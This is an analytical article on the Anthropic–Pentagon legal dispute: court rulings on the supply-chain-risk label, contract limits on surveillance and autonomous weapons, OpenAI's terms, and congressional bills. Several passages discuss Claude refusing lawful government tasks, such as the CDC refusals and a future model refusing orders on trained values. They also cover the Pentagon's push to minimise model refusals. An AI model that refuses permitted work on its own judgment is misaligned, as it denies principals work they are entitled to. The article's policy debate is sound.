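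Henderson's reading is more convincing, because the majority's covers almost everyone. It would include a software company that caps the number of users on a license, and every leading AI developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. The act's other conditions could still limit the Pentagon, but the majority applied them leniently. It allowed Hegseth to make "a clean break" without examining how each contractor used Claude, even though the act requires him to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available.

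The majority was just as lenient about notice. Hegseth had claimed urgency and designated Anthropic without hearing from it first. Bot Mutiny reported that Katsas held any error harmless because the Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting documents on March 19, the company responded, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to change his mind. The majority also rejected the constitutional claim, reasoning that the need for speed justified a hearing afterward. That urgency is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's decision to keep using Claude for up to six months. Officials could fairly answer that removing a model from live operations overnight would have been dangerous, but a slow removal also leaves time for a hearing beforehand.

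### Did Anthropic's speech cause the exclusion?

Katsas agreed with Lin that Anthropic's advocacy is protected speech and that the exclusion seriously harmed the company, but he saw "no causal connection" between the two, according to the passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still awarded it the July 2025 agreement. Officials kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay about the dangers of AI weapons and acted only once he had refused the contract term. Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's insults because in the same post Hegseth demanded access to Claude for every lawful purpose.

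The timing doesn't show whether the government was reacting to Amodei's refusal of the clause or to his criticism of the Pentagon's position, because he made both in a single public statement. Katsas was surely right that there would have been no break if Anthropic had agreed. But Michael had counted the company's dealings with the press against it in his memo, which is direct evidence that speech played some part. The passage in Reason addresses Hegseth's post but not the memo.

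The two courts were also judging different measures. Those before Lin included making the Federal Housing Finance Agency stop using Claude and barring military contractors from using it for unrelated work. A dispute over a Pentagon contract does not explain these measures, but retaliation explains them well. Katsas was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which Anthropic's refusal of the contract clause explains much better. Most likely, the refusal caused the break and Anthropic's public stand made the punishment so broad. That does not fully reconcile the rulings, since Lin found the Section 3252 designation retaliatory too.

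### How much control does Anthropic have over Claude?

The courts disagreed more about which technical facts mattered than about the facts themselves. Lin focused on the models the Pentagon already has, which Anthropic cannot alter or shut down. Katsas considered the next version. He wrote that Anthropic trains each new model and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

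He had signaled this at the hearing in May, when he said that even setting aside the fear of a kill switch, the model "is unpredictable" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

This is the government's best argument because it does not depend on anyone at Anthropic intending sabotage. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Katsas described how the company trains Claude on a "constitution", a set of principles meant to give the model its own values and character. Anthropic has also told the Pentagon that some military uses conflict with the company's values. A future Claude might therefore refuse a lawful order because Anthropic had sincerely trained it to follow those values. Katsas added that built-in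 restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing some tasks for government users.

But those refusals had little to do with the clause in dispute. The best-documented ones, at the CDC, came from the commercial version of Claude, while the two restrictions on the Pentagon were only contractual promises. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon tests each new model on the kinds of tasks planned for it and decides when to deploy it. The government offered no evidence that this testing was inadequate.

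Testing will never catch everything in an opaque model, but every developer's models are opaque, including those the Pentagon has replaced Claude with. Axios reported that at the May hearing the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested that the main issue was trust and pointed to a "very real prospect of new red lines". Expecting more conditions is a good reason for a customer to look for another supplier, but a much weaker reason to call the current one a threat to national security.

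### What remains in force

The two rulings are compatible. In a September filing, the Pentagon told the appeals court that the designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower statute. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Civilian agencies can buy Claude, and contractors can use it for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

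On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive branch. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the split vote and the conflict with Lin's reasoning also make a rehearing more likely.

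On April 2, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the ruling in Washington. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed the August judgment.

Contractors have to keep Claude out of their work for the Pentagon. This is difficult because some of their products already contain work done with Claude's help, and trade associations told Lin that their members had no clear guidance on what to do about these products. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised companies to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

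The law does not require contractors to go that far. But Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce Hegseth's wider ban quietly, by declining to hire companies that ignored it. Some businesses have been cautious even outside defense, and one Anthropic partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. CCIA argued that the uncertainty extends to other technology suppliers, since under the majority's reading an openly stated license restriction can be enough to make a company a supply chain risk.

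## Should an AI developer set limits on lawful government use?

The two courts ruled on how the Pentagon may treat a supplier that insists on conditions, but they did not settle whether a supplier should set conditions on a government's lawful use of its product.

### The case against developer limits

Critics of Anthropic argue from democratic accountability. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Writing for AFPI, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the terms of war belong to "those most accountable to the American people", not to companies seeking a profit. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a war, but voters have no such control over Amodei. If one supplier may attach its values to a sale, so may the companies that sell the Pentagon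 fuel, chips and satellite links.

The reply is that declining to sell a product for one purpose leaves the decision about that purpose with the government. Thayer himself grants that a company may turn down the government's business. The Pentagon could still build any weapon it wanted with another model, and within months it had replaced Claude. This reply is weaker when no substitute exists, as was nearly true on classified networks in early 2026. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, argued on this point that a company cannot market itself as indispensable to national defense and then choose when the country may use its technology. But the two restrictions were in Anthropic's terms from the start, so the Pentagon knew about them when it came to depend on Claude.

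In 2025, Albergotti raised the more practical objection that an agency may pay for an AI model and find out later that it cannot use the model for the job it had in mind. An agency that buys Microsoft Office doesn't have to worry about whether it uses Excel to track weapons or pencils, and government buyers have generally disapproved of suppliers who choose which uses to allow.

Excel, though, adds up weapons the same way it adds up pencils, whereas a language model makes judgments, such as whether a building is a barracks. It may be good at some kinds of judgment and bad at others, and its developer often knows which. This answers Albergotti on weapons, but Anthropic needs a different argument on surveillance, because Claude is probably good at sorting and combining records.

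AFPI also claims that a supplier's discretion creates operational uncertainty. Thayer argued that a supplier able to withhold, alter or condition access to critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. A commander planning an operation wants to know that the software will work, and the supplier's discretion makes that less certain.

A written limit that both sides know in advance creates fairly little uncertainty, since planners can work around it. The Pentagon's choice of replacement also fits poorly with this argument. OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it runs its models for the Pentagon only in the cloud, keeps full discretion over its "safety stack" (the filters and monitoring software around the model), and can update that software during the contract. Anthropic could do none of this with Claude Gov. If the Pentagon is worried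 about a supplier interfering in the middle of an operation, OpenAI has more means of doing so. The Pentagon may trust OpenAI more, but then it objects to Anthropic rather than to suppliers setting conditions.

### The case for them

A seller may decline work that its product cannot do safely. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, applied this to fully autonomous weapons. He thought they might one day be critical to national defense, but that current models were too unreliable to run them. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

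But a developer is a poor judge of its own product. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own models, and that the public needs independent assessments. She was criticizing developers that help the military, but her point applies equally to one that refuses. The office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation could do these assessments, but this year's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

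On surveillance, Anthropic argues that the law has not kept up with AI. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers who consulted an expert in national security law, explains how AI removes a practical limit on surveillance. An agency could always gather millions of messages, but it could not pay people to read them all, and a search for a dissident's name would miss every message that left the name out. An AI model can read every message and could give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. Older privacy rules worked partly because analysis was expensive, so Congress never had to write that protection into law.

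But Congress knows about the gap. Amodei noted that government purchases of personal data have drawn opposition from both parties, and they remain legal. Congress may have chosen to allow the practice, and if so, a company that forbids it by contract is working around that choice.

Defenders of Anthropic also compare its limits to ordinary commercial terms. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, argued that a company may decide which uses it sells its product for, and that a government that dislikes the terms can buy something else. Suppliers have long negotiated terms of use, and the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's two limits. The precedent is weaker than it looks, since typical software terms limit how many people may use a program, not what they may use it for. It supports Anthropic's right to ask for limits and the Pentagon's right to refuse them, but little more.

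Emil Michael told CBS in February that the law already forbids both uses. If he is right, all of this matters less. Two hypothetical cases can test his claim.

### Is the law enough?

OpenAI said it had secured the same protections that Anthropic sought while accepting "all lawful purposes", and it published excerpts from its contract on February 28, 2026. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. On March 2, OpenAI announced new language on surveillance and said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use its services.

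| Terms | Surveillance | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two restrictions | no "mass surveillance of Americans" | no "lethal autonomous warfare" |
| Bare "all lawful uses" clause | anything the law allows | anything the law allows |
| OpenAI's contract, as amended | no "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with "commercially acquired" personal data | no use to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control" |

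**Profiles from purchased data.** Suppose a Pentagon office buys a year of phone location and web browsing records on five million Americans from a data broker, without a warrant. It then uses an AI model to combine the records into a profile of each person, showing where they worship, which clinics they visit and which protests they attend.

Under an "all lawful uses" clause with no other limits, the office could do most of this. According to Astral Codex Ten, the government may analyze data it has bought from a company however it likes. The main enforceable exception, which the Supreme Court created in 2018, covers certain kinds of cell phone location data. So Michael's assurance holds only if "mass surveillance" excludes analysis of purchased records. Officials have used words this narrowly before. Astral Codex Ten cites a director of national intelligence who denied under oath that the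 National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. The denial was defensible only under the government's own special definition of "collect".

Anthropic's restriction would rule the project out. Its wording does not mention purchased data, but Amodei gave this very use as his example.

OpenAI's first version probably would not have forbidden the project. It covered only "private information", and SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, reported that this left the government free to use data from brokers. The amended clause names such data, and building the profiles is plainly deliberate. On an ordinary reading, the clause forbids the project more explicitly than Anthropic's restriction does. This is odd because Axios's anonymous source said that on February 27 the Pentagon was still asking Anthropic to allow this kind of analysis. Either the Pentagon conceded to OpenAI within three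 days what it had refused Anthropic, or it reads the clause more narrowly than most people would.

*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) gives reason to suspect that the narrower reading is correct. Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, points out that the new language opens with "consistent with applicable laws", which leaves the Pentagon to decide what the ban means, and prohibits only surveillance done "intentionally". If the office instead asked the model to find a foreign agent's contacts in the same records, and the model profiled thousands of Americans along the way, the office could call those profiles incidental. OpenAI's clause may well allow this, even though it stops the office from requesting such profiles outright.

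OpenAI's safety software, its "safety stack", might still block a lawful use. Tillipman considers it perhaps the most meaningful protection in the deal, but asks which contract term would prevail if that happened. In his January memo, Hegseth told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The Intercept obtained two documents in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimize its model's refusals, though both parties said these were drafts and that the final contract had no such term. OpenAI has some technical means of enforcing its looser terms, which Anthropic lacked for its stricter ones, but it may or may not be free to use them.

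Suppose a commander sends an armed drone into a ten-kilometer square for two hours to destroy enemy tanks. A model identifies the tanks, and the drone attacks them without anyone approving the individual strikes.

The main rule here is a Pentagon policy, not a statute. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 government paper described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can differ from weapon to weapon. The directive does not require a human decision for each strike. The commander in this case chose the place, time and type of target, which may be enough judgment. Senior officials must approve such a weapon before development and again before the military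 fields it, although the deputy secretary can waive these reviews in an emergency. Michael Horowitz, who presented the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported.

An "all lawful uses" clause with no other limits therefore permits the drone once it has passed testing and review. Michael was wrong to suggest that existing policy rules out such weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite the policy anyway. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that on June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that.

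Anthropic's restriction forbids the drone as described. It is less clear whether it would forbid a drone whose operator watched the video feed and could call off an attack. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely", and Anthropic's complaint refers to lethal autonomous warfare "without human oversight". A supervised drone might be allowed under either wording.

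The ban in OpenAI's contract applies only if a law or policy "requires human control" over the drone. The directive requires human *judgment*, so the ban may not cover anything. OpenAI argues that its contract locks in the rules as they stood at signing, but in the published excerpt the 2023 date is in the sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers only to "Department policy", with no date. Astral Codex Ten and its expert also doubted that courts would read "all lawful purposes" as referring to the rules at signing.

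OpenAI's better argument is that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model running on the weapon itself, which the cloud-only deal does not allow. Astral Codex Ten answered that a model in the cloud could steer a drone over a data link, as a human pilot does. That works only if the enemy doesn't jam the link, so the cloud condition keeps OpenAI's models out of some autonomous weapons, including many that a military would most want.

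In both cases the law permits what Anthropic refused, so officials cannot defend the "all lawful uses" clause by saying that it changes nothing. Whether the law should permit it is a political question.

### Criticism of the two restrictions

Wittes, the editor of the legal publication Lawfare, supports Anthropic's lawsuit and likes that it is trying to set limits, but he thinks it has set them badly. The officials who complained in 2025 that Anthropic's public policy was vague had a similar objection.

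He points out that "mass surveillance" is not a term in American surveillance law and that some of what it describes is harmless. The Pentagon may film everyone who walks up to its doors and match the faces against pictures of known terrorists. Researchers analyze vaccination records in bulk. A military planner may need to know where Americans live in an area before bombing it, which uses mass data to protect them. Wittes doubted in March that the weapons restriction covered any actual use, because the military had no fully autonomous weapons it wanted Claude to run. He also asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help shoot down incoming drones and missiles, since falling debris can kill people even though the targets are machines.

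Wittes proposes barring Claude from *acquiring* bulk data on Americans covertly and without a warrant or other legal process, even if the acquisition is lawful. Claude could still analyze data the government already holds. This rule is much clearer than a ban on "mass surveillance", and it extends beyond communications to satellite images and medical records. But it would let Claude build the five million profiles if the government had bought the records lawfully, and Amodei was worried about what AI can do with such records once somebody has them. Anthropic has since moved further from Wittes's position. Its public Usage Policy of November 2026 covers analysis of previously collected data.

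Other critics find the restrictions far too narrow. They point to the February strike on the school in Minab, Iran. Amodei said in June that the strike would not have breached Anthropic's red lines even if Claude had played a part. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), the military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with the help of a platform that runs Claude. The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* asked how this fitted with Anthropic's seemingly principled stand on autonomous weapons.

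A human who approves targets quickly may add little to the model's judgment. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people share that work, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on the school. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026) cites a New Yorker report that the Maven targeting system let a person go from identifying a target to destroying it in four clicks. It also cites the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who blamed Maven and the officials behind it much more than Claude. According to Baker, old information led Maven to the school, which had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016.

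If Baker is right, neither a ban on autonomous weapons nor a more reliable language model would have saved the school. Still, Minab shows a weakness in Anthropic's reasoning. The company refuses autonomous strikes because Claude makes mistakes with grave consequences. Claude can make the same mistakes when it proposes a target to a tired officer, and Anthropic's restriction relies on the officer to catch them. CSIS argues that software that selects targets should count as part of a weapon system. A developer that accepted this view would need rules on how fast people approve targets and what they check first, but Anthropic could not monitor whether people followed them.

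### Rules made by Congress

Tillipman thinks both companies are trying to do by contract what only public law can do. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman told his staff that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively tell the government "We'll do whatever you want." Contracts are also hard for outsiders to check. The Intercept had to sue for the Pentagon's AI agreements, and the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section in OpenAI's agreement.

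The parties can also rewrite a contract at any time, as OpenAI did over a weekend under public pressure and as the Pentagon demanded of Anthropic. Enforcement comes late, because under ordinary federal contracts a supplier that disputes what the government is doing must usually keep working and seek money afterward. Prototype agreements like Anthropic's don't have to include even that procedure. Ending the contract doesn't undo a use that has already happened, and the supplier may not be able to end it. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

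A statute would be public and would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought. Several Democrats introduced bills in the spring of 2026, including Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin, Mark Kelly and Kirsten Gillibrand. The proposal that has advanced furthest is in the Senate's annual defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027, which the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June by 18 votes to 9. The bill's AI provisions largely follow a bill by the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them.

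The Senate text would turn the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would log failures and near misses in a central repository. The bill would also ban letting AI decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It would prohibit using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

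That wording would seem to stop the profiling project, though the Arms Control Association found the surveillance protections less specific than those in other Democratic proposals. The drone could still be used under the bill. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted that the bill does not specify what human judgment would involve, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems. If the bill became law as written, Anthropic would get most of what it wanted on surveillance but lose the argument over weapons, except for its claim that Claude in particular isn't ready for use in them.

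By mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill, while the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The House version would also require the Pentagon to update its policies on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The two chambers must agree on one text before the provisions can become law. A milder bipartisan Senate bill would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, Vincent (2026) reported on October 8 in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

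These are rules for the military, so they probably wouldn't apply to the FBI, the Secret Service or ICE. Requests from contractors working for those agencies started the first conflict. The administration has been moving in the opposite direction on civilian agencies. By March 2026 the General Services Administration had drafted a clause extending the "any lawful" standard to civilian purchases. Tillipman says the clause would forbid AI systems to refuse work because of a supplier's own policies.
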